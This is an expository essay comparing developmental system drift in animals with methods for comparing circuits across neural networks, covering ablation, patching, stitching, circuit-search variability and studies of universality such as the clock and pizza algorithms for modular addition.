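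Two years later, Ludwig and colleagues joined half of the *D. melanogaster* sequence to the other half from *D. pseudoobscura*. These chimeras did not produce a normal stripe. Changes in one half of each natural sequence must have compensated for changes in the other, which transplanting the intact sequences could not reveal. The mixed linear network described earlier failed for the same reason.

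Some transplants work in only one direction. Lowe and Stolfi (2018), in *Developmental system drift in motor ganglion patterning between distantly related tunicates*, compared two kinds of sea squirt, *Ciona* and *Molgula*, whose lineages separated about 390 million years ago. Their larvae have the same arrangement of nerve cells for swimming. In both, the gene *Dmbx* is active in one pair of cells whose fibres cross the body before running towards the tail.

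Lowe and Stolfi attached the control sequence of *Dmbx* to a gene for a fluorescent protein. The *Ciona* sequence lit up the correct cells in *Molgula occidentalis*. The sequence from a related species, *Molgula oculata*, also worked in *M. occidentalis*, but it did not light up these cells in *Ciona*. It did light up other *Ciona* tissues, so the transplanted DNA was probably not generally faulty. If the researchers had tested only the *Ciona* sequence in *Molgula*, they might have concluded that the two sequences were interchangeable.

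They suggest two explanations. *Dmbx* becomes active one cell division earlier in *M. occidentalis*, so *Molgula* may switch it on with proteins that the *Ciona* cells lack, while also having the proteins that the *Ciona* sequence needs. Or the same proteins may control the gene in both animals but have changed together with their binding sites. The experiment shows that the sequences are not fully compatible, but not which explanation is right.

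Sequence similarity is a poor guide to whether a transplant will work. According to *Variable levels of drift in tunicate cardiopharyngeal gene regulatory elements*, the control sequences of another sea squirt gene, *Otx*, work across species despite extensive rearrangement of their binding sites. In *Conservation of peripheral nervous system formation mechanisms in divergent ascidian embryos*, Coulcher, Roure and colleagues (2020) found that gene regulation was largely conserved among four sea squirts, except in *Molgula*, even though the control sequences were not.

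### Matched ablation and patching

The network counterpart of silencing a gene is to ablate or patch a component. Consider a common test of language models called indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, John and Mary go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should supply "Mary" as the next word. To patch a component, a researcher needs three runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record its internal activity.
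2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for example one with different names, so that the right answer changes or disappears.
3. Run it on one of the prompts again, but give one component the activity it had on the other.

If replacing a component's value in the original run with its value from the corrupted run makes the model answer incorrectly, the model needed the information in that component. If putting the component's original value into the corrupted run makes the model answer correctly again, that information was enough to restore the answer.

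The researcher has to use the same prompts, the same corruption and the same kind of replacement in both models, and also has to decide which components correspond. If one model descends from the other, matching components by position is a reasonable starting point. If not, the researcher can look for components that respond to similar inputs or have similar effects. A poor match can itself create a false difference.

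The same procedure may disturb one model more than the other, just as the same feeding method silenced genes more strongly in one worm. For example, setting a component's output to zero may change one model only mildly but produce internal activity in another unlike any that occurred in training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared three kinds of replacement. The extracted circuits still worked well with values from corrupted prompts, but zeros reduced accuracy to near chance in the larger models. A small advantage that circuits had shown on the kind of token used to find them also disappeared.

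One useful control is to remove an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same types. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use this control to measure how much a circuit matters:

necessity = (accuracy after random removal − accuracy after circuit removal) / normal accuracy

Suppose two models normally score 90% and both fall to 35% when a researcher removes the circuit. In model 1, random removal leaves accuracy at 80%, so the circuit's necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.50. In model 2, random removal already lowers accuracy to 40%, so the circuit's necessity is only 0.06. Despite the identical raw results, model 2 is fragile in general, and its circuit itself matters little. The same calculation can also reveal a false difference, where one model loses more accuracy only because it is more fragile.

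### How backup components hide a part's role

In neural networks, as in the vulva, redundancy can make an important part look dispensable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2023 study in which McGrath and colleagues ablated important attention heads and found that other heads increased their contributions, partly making up for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. Other researchers have seen similar backup heads in the circuit for indirect object identification.

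Removal and restoration give opposite impressions of a redundant part. In a simple case with two components, A and B, the results would be:

| How A and B combine | Remove A | Remove A and B | Restore only A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Behaviour remains | Behaviour fails | Behaviour returns |
| Both are necessary | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails | Behaviour does not return |

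A researcher who only removed A would overlook it in the redundant model, and one who only restored A would overlook it in the other model. Using both methods helps avoid these mistakes. Real backup components may compensate only partly, so the results will often be less clear than in the table.

Backups can make two models with the same main mechanism look different. Suppose heads A and B are both active in model 1, while model 2 has lost B but still uses A in the same way. Removing A then stops the behaviour only in model 2, because B can still produce it in model 1, even though both models use A. The models do differ in redundancy, which could matter to a developer who wants to disable the behaviour by removing one head.

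One remedy is to remove components together, as biologists did with the vulva double mutants, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, such as Pythia-160m, has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers can narrow the search by ablating one head, recording which other heads' outputs change, and then ablating those heads too. They would still miss a backup whose output stays the same because it was already contributing enough.

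### Joining the layers of two models

Researchers can also transplant part of one neural network into another, a method called stitching. They run an input through the early layers of network A, convert the resulting activity with an adapter, and pass it to the later layers of network B. The adapter, usually a simple linear map, is needed because A and B may represent the same information with different patterns of activity. Researchers train only the adapter. If the stitched network performs about as well as the originals, B's later layers can use the information from A's early layers.

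An imaginary example shows why this does not prove that the mechanisms are the same. Suppose two networks, A and B, output whether the sum of two whole numbers is odd. Halfway through, A has computed whether each number is odd and stored the results as p and q, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. Its later layers determine whether exactly one of them is 1. B has already computed the answer, r, by the halfway point, and its later layers only output it.

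Stitching the early layers of B to the later layers of A works perfectly. The adapter sends r in place of p and 0 in place of q, so exactly one value is 1 whenever the sum is odd. But B could have computed r with another algorithm, such as adding the numbers and checking whether the total is odd. The stitch would then work just as well, because A's later layers receive only the result.

The reverse stitch fails because no linear combination of p and q can separate the two odd cases, (1, 0) and (0, 1), from the two even cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so B's later layers can get at most three of the four right. But B may have used the same algorithm as A and finished it in earlier layers. The failure would then be a false difference caused by where the researcher cut the networks. Similarly, *Molgula* activates *Dmbx* at an earlier stage than *Ciona* does, which Lowe and Stolfi give as one possible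 explanation for their one-way transplant.

Testing both directions and several pairs of layers reduces this risk. Making the adapter more powerful is a worse solution, because a small neural network could calculate r from p and q itself. The stitch would then succeed partly because the researcher had added a missing step. A useful control is to replace A's early layers with untrained ones and fit the adapter again. If the stitched network still performs well, its performance comes mostly from the adapter and B's later layers.

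The linear gene networks described earlier are an extreme case, because the matrix V is a perfect adapter between them, yet deleting the same molecule from each has opposite effects. A successful stitch therefore shows that two networks' representations are compatible at that point. Researchers need to ablate parts on both sides of the join to find out whether the networks produce and use those representations in the same way.

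### When a search finds different circuits for one mechanism

The methods above are most useful once a researcher knows which components to test. Automated searches can find them, but they introduce false differences of their own. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the study of copying rare and common tokens, mainly used a search called ACDC. It starts with all the connections in a model and replaces the signal on each one with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the output changes by less than a set amount, ACDC deletes the connection.

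Each deletion ACDC makes affects the next test. If two connections provide the same information, ACDC can safely delete either one but then has to keep the other. Small changes in the prompts can determine which one it keeps, so the search may find different circuits in a model whose mechanism has not changed.

The study measured the overlap between circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number found in either. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest of its five models, circuits for different token frequencies had an average overlap of 0.366. Circuits from repeated searches at the same frequency had an overlap of only 0.385. The low overlap between frequencies is therefore weak evidence for different mechanisms, because most of the variation came from repeating the search rather than changing the frequency.

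The researchers then tested whether the connections found at only one frequency had a specialised function. They started with the connections common to all frequencies and added those found at only one. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the frequency where the search had found the extra connections and by 0.733 on the others, so the extra connections helped 97% as much on the other frequencies. The researchers also transplanted internal activity between prompts with rare and common tokens. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the transplanted activity at least 94% of the time.

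To check that these tests do not always indicate a shared mechanism, the researchers trained small models on two rules. Depending on the first token of the prompt, a model had to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing. Separate ablations confirmed that six models relied on different components for the two rules. In those models, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the tests can detect a real difference. However, the models were small and built for the purpose, and a difference in a large language model might be harder to find.

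Some transfers in the main experiment also worked better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with less common tokens were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, but only 71.7% accurate the other way round. The study attributes this to circuit size, since the circuits for less common tokens were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. A one-way transfer between two models could likewise come from something like circuit size rather than a difference in mechanism.

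All these comparisons were within one model at a time. Someone comparing two models should therefore repeat the search several times in each, to see how much the circuits vary within a single model. A difference between the models means little unless it is clearly larger than this variation. Both models' circuits must also be scored by the same rule. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection from a component in the circuit, while others keep only the connections their search selected. For the connections common to all conditions, keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

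### More than one explanation for the same network

A more careful search may not solve the problem, because a network can have several equally good explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, who trained small networks on simple logical functions and checked every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several ways to interpret a single circuit. When they began with possible algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one fitted. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

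Two research teams could therefore study identical copies of a network and describe different mechanisms without either making a mistake. A team could also make the opposite error of concluding that two networks work alike because the same algorithm fits both, although another algorithm would have fitted one of them equally well. The researcher needs an intervention for which the competing explanations predict different results. If no such intervention exists at the chosen level of description, there may be no single correct answer at that level.

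The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including arithmetic, logic and science questions, from five language models. Two search methods applied to the same task found circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks found circuits with an overlap of 0.56. A researcher who used a different method on each model could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between mechanisms.

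High overlap can be just as misleading. When Li and Subramani treated attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers between the attention layers) as the components, a task's own circuit was hardly more important for that task than other tasks' circuits were. With the method that produced the 0.56 overlap, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks. Many of the components the search found were probably general ones that the model needs for almost any task.

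Individual neurons gave nearly the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing other tasks' neurons. But the neurons varied from one prompt to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples made up a median of 3.9% of each example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for the larger components. Two models could therefore share most of their larger components for reasons unrelated to the task, or share few neurons only because the researcher used different prompts.

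This suggests adding an unrelated task to any comparison. If two models' refusal circuits overlap no more than one model's refusal circuit overlaps with the other's arithmetic circuit, the overlap is poor evidence of a shared refusal mechanism. Shared general machinery is still relevant, because a model may need it to refuse a request as well as to do arithmetic.

### Sun and Toneva's test for a shared interpretation

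One network can have many valid circuits, so *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes comparing whole sets of networks. It defines an interpretation as a description of a network's algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and an implementation as any network that fits that description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have exactly the same implementations.

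In practice, two sets of implementations will rarely match exactly, so Sun and Toneva measure how far apart they are. For each implementation in one set, they take the distance to the nearest implementation in the other, then do the same in reverse. The largest of these distances is the distance between the interpretations. As a simplified example, suppose each implementation is a point on a line. If one interpretation has implementations at 0 and 1 and the other at 0 and 3, the distance is 2, because the point at 3 is 2 away from the nearest point in the other set, which is at 1.

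Nobody can list every implementation of a real model's algorithm, so Sun and Toneva's test samples them. It creates variants of each model by changing components outside the relevant circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then measures how accurately a linear map can convert one network's internal activity into another's, in both directions. If the models share an interpretation, a variant of model 1 should be no closer to another variant of model 1 than to a variant of model 2.

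Let p₁ be the proportion of trials in which two variants of model 1 are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of model 2. Let p₂ be the corresponding proportion for model 2. The score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the test cannot distinguish the models, both proportions should be about 0.5, which gives a score of 1. If each model's variants always resemble one another more than they resemble the other model's, both proportions are 1 and the score is 0.

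Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they already knew. They designed six ways to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, while two counted or looked for duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The score can therefore reflect how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are the same.

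Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, a task for which earlier researchers had reported different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Pythia models of very different sizes scored highly with one another, so an explanation of a small model may sometimes apply to a much larger one. Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores.

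The test doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but it does require knowing which components can be changed without altering it. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had already found. If a search missed an important component, changing that component may alter the algorithm, and the variants will no longer represent the original model. The test avoids some of the ambiguity of comparing individual circuits but still depends on the methods used to find them.

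The formula can also give a perfect score of 1 to two sets of variants that are clearly different. If model 1's variants are all very similar and model 2's are spread widely around them, p₁ could be 1 and p₂ could be 0, which still gives a score of 1. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would show the difference.

Sun and Toneva also prove limits on what similar internal activity can show. Let D be the distance between two interpretations and d the distance between the two networks' internal activity. Under their assumptions,

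(d − e) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + e + 2ω

Here e combines the difference between the networks' outputs with the error in converting between each network's internal activity and its output. L is the largest factor by which a small change in the circuit can be magnified in the internal activity, and ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from that activity. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ from one another.

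If d is large enough, the left side shows that the interpretations must differ. A small d is less conclusive, because D could still be as large as the right side allows. If an interpretation is so vague that very different networks fit it, κ₁ or κ₂ will be large and the upper limit will barely constrain D. The proof also assumes that linear maps can capture the relevant information, which may not be true of every network.

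Even a reliable high score would apply only to the level of description that the test compares. The linear map can combine activity from many components, so two models can score highly even when they use different heads for the same function.

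## What has been found among separately trained networks

Many researchers have compared separately trained networks, as Sun and Toneva did with GPT-2 and Pythia. These networks have no common ancestor, so the comparisons test for convergence rather than drift. Studying drift requires following one lineage, as some researchers have done with Pythia models through training. Comparisons of separate networks are still useful for judging a new version that a developer has trained from scratch, and they show how similar two networks can be without shared descent.

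### Strong and weak universality

The universality hypothesis is that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in an image. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2020, after finding curve detectors in the early layers of many image models.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguished two forms of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models follow the same underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly describes the weak form as convergence on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation,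 even when models encode them differently.

If the strong form is true, a researcher who finds a circuit in one model can expect to find it in the next. If only the weak form is true, the researcher can expect the same kind of algorithm but has to locate its parts again.

Some differences between networks may only be differences in coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that features learned by networks trained from two random seeds pointed in different directions until the researchers rotated one network's internal activity to match the other's. A rotation is a special case of the matrix V that relates equivalent gene networks in Schiffman and Ralph's model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* predicts that tools based on a network's activity will transfer between seeds better than tools based on its weights, if researchers apply the rotation first.

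### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-studied test of universality is addition modulo n, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. When n = 12, for example, 7 + 8 = 3. A small network can learn this task perfectly, and researchers can work out in detail how it computes the answer. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks arranged the numbers in a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2π/n, and has the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa).

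The network gives each possible answer c a score and chooses the highest. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two ways of calculating it:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock algorithm adds the two angles, and its score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, because cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. The attention mechanism can do this multiplication.

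The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. On a clock face, the midpoint between 7 and 8 is just inside the rim, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 is directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 3 on the clock, so the network has to give the same answer for opposite directions, and each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza. This requires absolute values but no multiplication, so it suits the ReLU units in these networks, which replace negative numbers with zero.

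The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. It makes some sums harder than others:

| Sum | Candidate answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 | 3 (right) | 1 | 0.97 |
| 7 + 8 | 4 (wrong) | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 (right) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 + 7 | 9 (wrong) | 0.87 | 0 |

The numbers 7 and 8 are neighbours, so the factor is cos 15°, or 0.97. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and the factor is cos 90°, or 0. Every answer then scores 0, so the network cannot identify the correct one.

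Networks compensate for this by using several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, each step goes k times as far around, so w becomes 2πk/n. Zhong and colleagues used n = 59, and one of their pizza networks relied mainly on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that are 26 apart, the factor is 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. The network was 32.8% accurate when the researchers kept one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

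In the same network, each main circle had a companion with twice its frequency. A companion's score is −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)). With n = 12, the right answer to 1 + 7 scores 1, but the right answer to 7 + 8 scores −0.87. The companions therefore help only when the two numbers are far apart, and by themselves they were 16.7% accurate. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they formed early in training to compensate for the main circles' weaknesses and later lost most of their influence. If so, they resemble the vestigial structures Saphra describes.

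### Do the clock and the pizza differ?

Zhong and colleagues presented the clock and the pizza as distinct algorithms. They trained some networks with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. When they isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. They then trained networks with settings between these two. As the setting moved from constant toward ordinary attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched closer to ordinary attention. All of these networks solved the task perfectly.

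Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm. They group all the neurons that share a frequency f and look at the inputs those neurons receive in the first layer after attention. Each pair of numbers (a, b) gives one point, and together the points form a shape, or manifold. Their theory assumes that each neuron's input is a sum of two waves:

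cos(2πfa/n + φᴸ) + cos(2πfb/n + φᴿ)

The phases φᴸ and φᴿ set where each wave starts. If they are equal in every neuron, the points form a flat disc, which is the pizza's set of averaged points. If the phases are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The paper places both shapes in one class of manifolds because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. The clock's circle of added angles cannot occur in this layer under these assumptions.

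The researchers then examined Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks and found a disc in both, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variation. They also trained hundreds of new networks with n = 59. The two phases were usually close to equal, whether attention was ordinary or constant.

The reunification assumes that first-layer neurons follow the two-wave formula, that their two phases come from the same statistical distribution, and that the network uses the same table of coordinates for both numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that these conditions hold in the vast majority of the networks they tested, but a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also respond to a + b directly, as the clock algorithm requires. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how sensitive the output is to each of the two numbers, still separates the two kinds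 of network clearly on average, though not in every case.

Some networks may fall outside the theorem. Zhong and colleagues tested for circular arrangements of the numbers in networks they had trained to perfect accuracy. Only 34% of the one-layer networks passed, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The test was strict, so a network could fail it and still make some use of circles, but other networks that failed arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

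The disagreement is therefore partly about the level of description. The networks differ in how strongly they use attention to multiply, but their first layers mostly produce the same kind of shape. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, proposes a still more general description based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, certain sets of remainders identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. In the networks, neurons with one frequency narrow the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it to different sets. Only the right answer fits them all well. The paper reports this pattern in both clock and pizza networks, but the description is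 so general that it would probably fit many networks that combine several frequencies.

### The same algorithm with different parts

Chughtai and colleagues tested universality on a wider range of tasks by training networks to combine operations from mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. One reordering followed by another is equivalent to a single reordering in the set. The networks were given two operations, a and b, and trained to name the operation c that results from combining them.

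They concluded that the networks use representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every operation a, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two operations. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, and use the sum of the result's diagonal entries as the score.

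This score is highest when c = ab, because c then exactly undoes the combined operation. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with two architectures on seven groups, using four random seeds for each combination, and found this algorithm in every network. But most groups have several representations, and the networks did not always learn the same ones. In 50 runs on the group of reorderings of five objects, networks most often learned two representations, but some learned more, and which ones they learned varied with the seed. They did not always learn the simplest ones. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as good evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

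Their conclusion depends on having identified the algorithm correctly, and in 2024 Stander and colleagues proposed a different one for the same task. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. In these networks, the matrices permute a small set of vectors, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of those vectors. They argue that this brings the two earlier explanations closer together.

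They tested their account by turning it into a program that uses a network's weights to prove a minimum accuracy without trying every input. For the reorderings of five objects, the program proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. There is less evidence that the explanation applies to the other 55%, though they may still work the same way, since a network can be more accurate than the program can prove.

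### Changing only the random seed

Language models learn many tasks at once, so researchers can rarely describe their algorithms this completely. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked the simpler question of whether two models with the same design and data end up with the same attention heads. They trained small models in 26 configurations, using 50 different seeds for each configuration with two, four or eight layers and 5 for each with 12 layers.

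For each attention head in one model, the researchers found the head in the same layer of another model with the most similar attention pattern over 100 prompts. A score of 1 means that the two patterns match perfectly. In one eight-layer configuration, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Even unrelated heads would score above zero, because attention weights are never negative and the researchers chose the best match each time, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads were the same.

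Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. In the later layers, unstable heads tended to matter more to the model than other heads in the same layer. A circuit that depends on such heads could be hard to find again after retraining. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the individual heads. This fits the idea that models can carry the same information while dividing the work differently among their heads.

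Models trained with AdamW, which includes weight decay, had noticeably more stable heads than those trained with the related Adam method. How universal a circuit seems may therefore depend on training choices that barely affect the model's performance.

### Transformers and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with Mamba-130M. Mamba carries information forward in a state that it updates with each new token, and has no attention heads. The two models were trained on the same data and used the same tokenizer.

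The researchers could not match heads, so they matched features. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then ran both models on a million tokens and paired each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely. Two further comparisons helped them interpret the result:

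| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from a second autoencoder trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Features of another Pythia model, trained from a different seed | 0.725 |
| Features of Mamba | 0.681 |

Random features scored below 0.2. Retraining the autoencoder on the same model lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.806. Changing the seed lowered it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture by another 0.044. These effects may not be strictly additive, but without the first two comparisons, one could easily have blamed the architecture for a mismatch that came mostly from the autoencoder.

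Correlated features do not prove that the models use the same circuit. Wang, Ge and colleagues therefore also studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" has appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B". Mamba's induction circuit had a similar structure to a Transformer's, except that Mamba often stores information about a token one position later.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a much less optimistic result, that only 5% of features transfer between architectures. This figure is a proportion of features, while the 0.681 is an average correlation, so the two do not directly contradict each other, but they show how much an estimate of universality can depend on the measure.

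### One circuit in English and Chinese

If circuits were similar because of shared training data, models trained on different languages should be less alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Same but Different: Structural Similarities and Differences in Multilingual Language Modeling* by comparing GPT-2 small, trained on English, with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture and number of weights. They used indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to name the person who receives something.

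GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.5% of cases, and the Chinese model did so in 84.5%. In both, the researchers found heads that detect the repeated name, heads that stop later heads from attending to it, and heads that copy the remaining name. Because these heads were mostly in different positions, the result supports weak universality more than strong universality. The models also differed in function. GPT-2 has "negative name movers", which counteract other heads' promotion of names, while the Chinese model instead has a head that suppresses the repeated name using information directly from the heads that detect it.

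The search started from a circuit that other researchers had already described in GPT-2, which may have made similarities easier to find than differences. Still, the models shared no training text, so shared data cannot easily explain the resemblance. The shared architecture or the task could explain it, since the sentences have nearly the same structure in both languages.

### Differences between model families

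Comparisons of larger models have found more differences. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) compare numbers, a task they all solved reliably. Qwen models were highly consistent across sizes, with a few attention heads supplying the signal the task needed. In other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

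Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Xu selected heads by what they pay attention to, removed their specific contribution by replacing their output with an average, and repeated the test with random heads from the same layers. On indirect object identification, the results were:

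| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Change without heads that attend to the previous token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Change without heads that attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Change without heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. Xu found that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had both the same most important type of head and a similar effect size. Requiring similar effect sizes makes matches rare, so this result is weaker than it sounds. In OLMoE, for example, the heads that attend to the previous token were the most important on three of the four tasks, but their effect sizes differed too much to count as matches.

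Redundancy may also explain some of the differences. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the right name did no harm by itself, but removing them together with the heads that attend to the repeated name caused a 53-point drop and made the wrong name more likely than the right one. The models might therefore share more components than they appear to in the table, but rely on them to different degrees.

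The prompts probably matter too. Xu found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name in only 57% of cases, compared with 99.5% in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' study. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that, even within one model, a circuit extracted with one version of a task often failed on another. A difference between Xu's models and the earlier GPT-2 circuit could therefore come partly from the prompts, though Xu used the same prompts for all three larger models.

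### Weights, data or design

Models in one family, such as those in the Qwen result, may resemble one another because of inherited weights, shared data or similar designs. Inherited weights are the least likely explanation when the models differ in size, because a developer cannot simply copy the weights of one into the other, although a developer can make a smaller model by removing parts of a larger one. Distillation could also make the models alike.

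Existing studies separate these explanations only partly:

| Models compared | Training data | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia seeds | Same | Same | Average feature correlation of 0.725 |
| Pythia and Mamba | Same | Different | Average feature correlation of 0.681 |
| GPT-2 and CPM-distilled | Different | Same architecture | Nearly the same types of head |
| OLMo and OLMoE | Same source | Similar, but OLMoE has experts | Different types of head matter most |

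The comparison of GPT-2 and CPM-distilled suggests that models can develop similar circuits without sharing data. OLMo and OLMoE share data and most of their design, but comparing them suggests that this may not be enough to produce similar circuits. However, Xu tested only one model of each kind, so the difference could be due to the random seed instead of the experts. Wang, Ge and colleagues avoided this problem by including a second Pythia seed.

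*What, Where, and How* (2026) has a similar limitation. It compared two models of computer code on two languages and found that which concepts the models had circuits for depended on the task, while where the circuits were and how they were organised depended on the model. It acknowledges that "model" here covers every difference between the two training runs, including data, architecture and starting weights, and that separating these factors requires changing one at a time.

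For Qwen, this would mean training Qwen's design and another family's design on each family's data, with several seeds for each of the four combinations. If the circuit appears only in networks with Qwen's design, whichever data they are trained on, the design is responsible. If it appears in both designs but only with Qwen's data, the data are responsible. It might also appear only when Qwen's design is trained on Qwen's data. None of these networks would share weights, so inheritance would need a separate test. Researchers could train two copies of one checkpoint further and compare them with two networks trained from different seeds on the same data. If the two copies were more alike than the separate networks, the extra similarity would be evidence of inheritance. No study discussed here has done all of this, and it would be expensive with models of several billion parameters.

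### The case for convergence and the Umwelt hypothesis

Researchers also debate the broader question of whether all capable systems, including brains, will come to represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they will, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. The name refers to Plato's image of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of one world, and a model with enough capacity and data will recover the structure behind them. The hypothesis concerns representations, meaning the information that systems encode and how they arrange it, so it could be true even if the circuits that use the information differ.

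Researchers have found similar representations in networks with different architectures, starting weights and training objectives, and even between language and vision models. Some of these representations also resemble activity in the human brain. Humans, mice and many artificial networks all have detectors for edges at particular angles. A good explanation is that such detectors are an optimal way to encode natural images when energy is limited. Exposure to the same world is also a simpler explanation for these similarities than a separate coincidence in each case.

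*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* likewise counts universal behaviour across systems as one of five signs that such a theory is emerging. It says this behaviour has become more common as the field has scaled up and settled on best practices. Scale could be responsible, but so could the best practices, which make networks' designs more alike.

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that similar conditions are the better explanation. They think a system's representations depend on its constraints, so systems become alike where their constraints overlap. These constraints include an organism's senses, body, goals and energy supply, or a network's architecture, data and training objective. The title refers to an organism's Umwelt, the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet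 light but not red.

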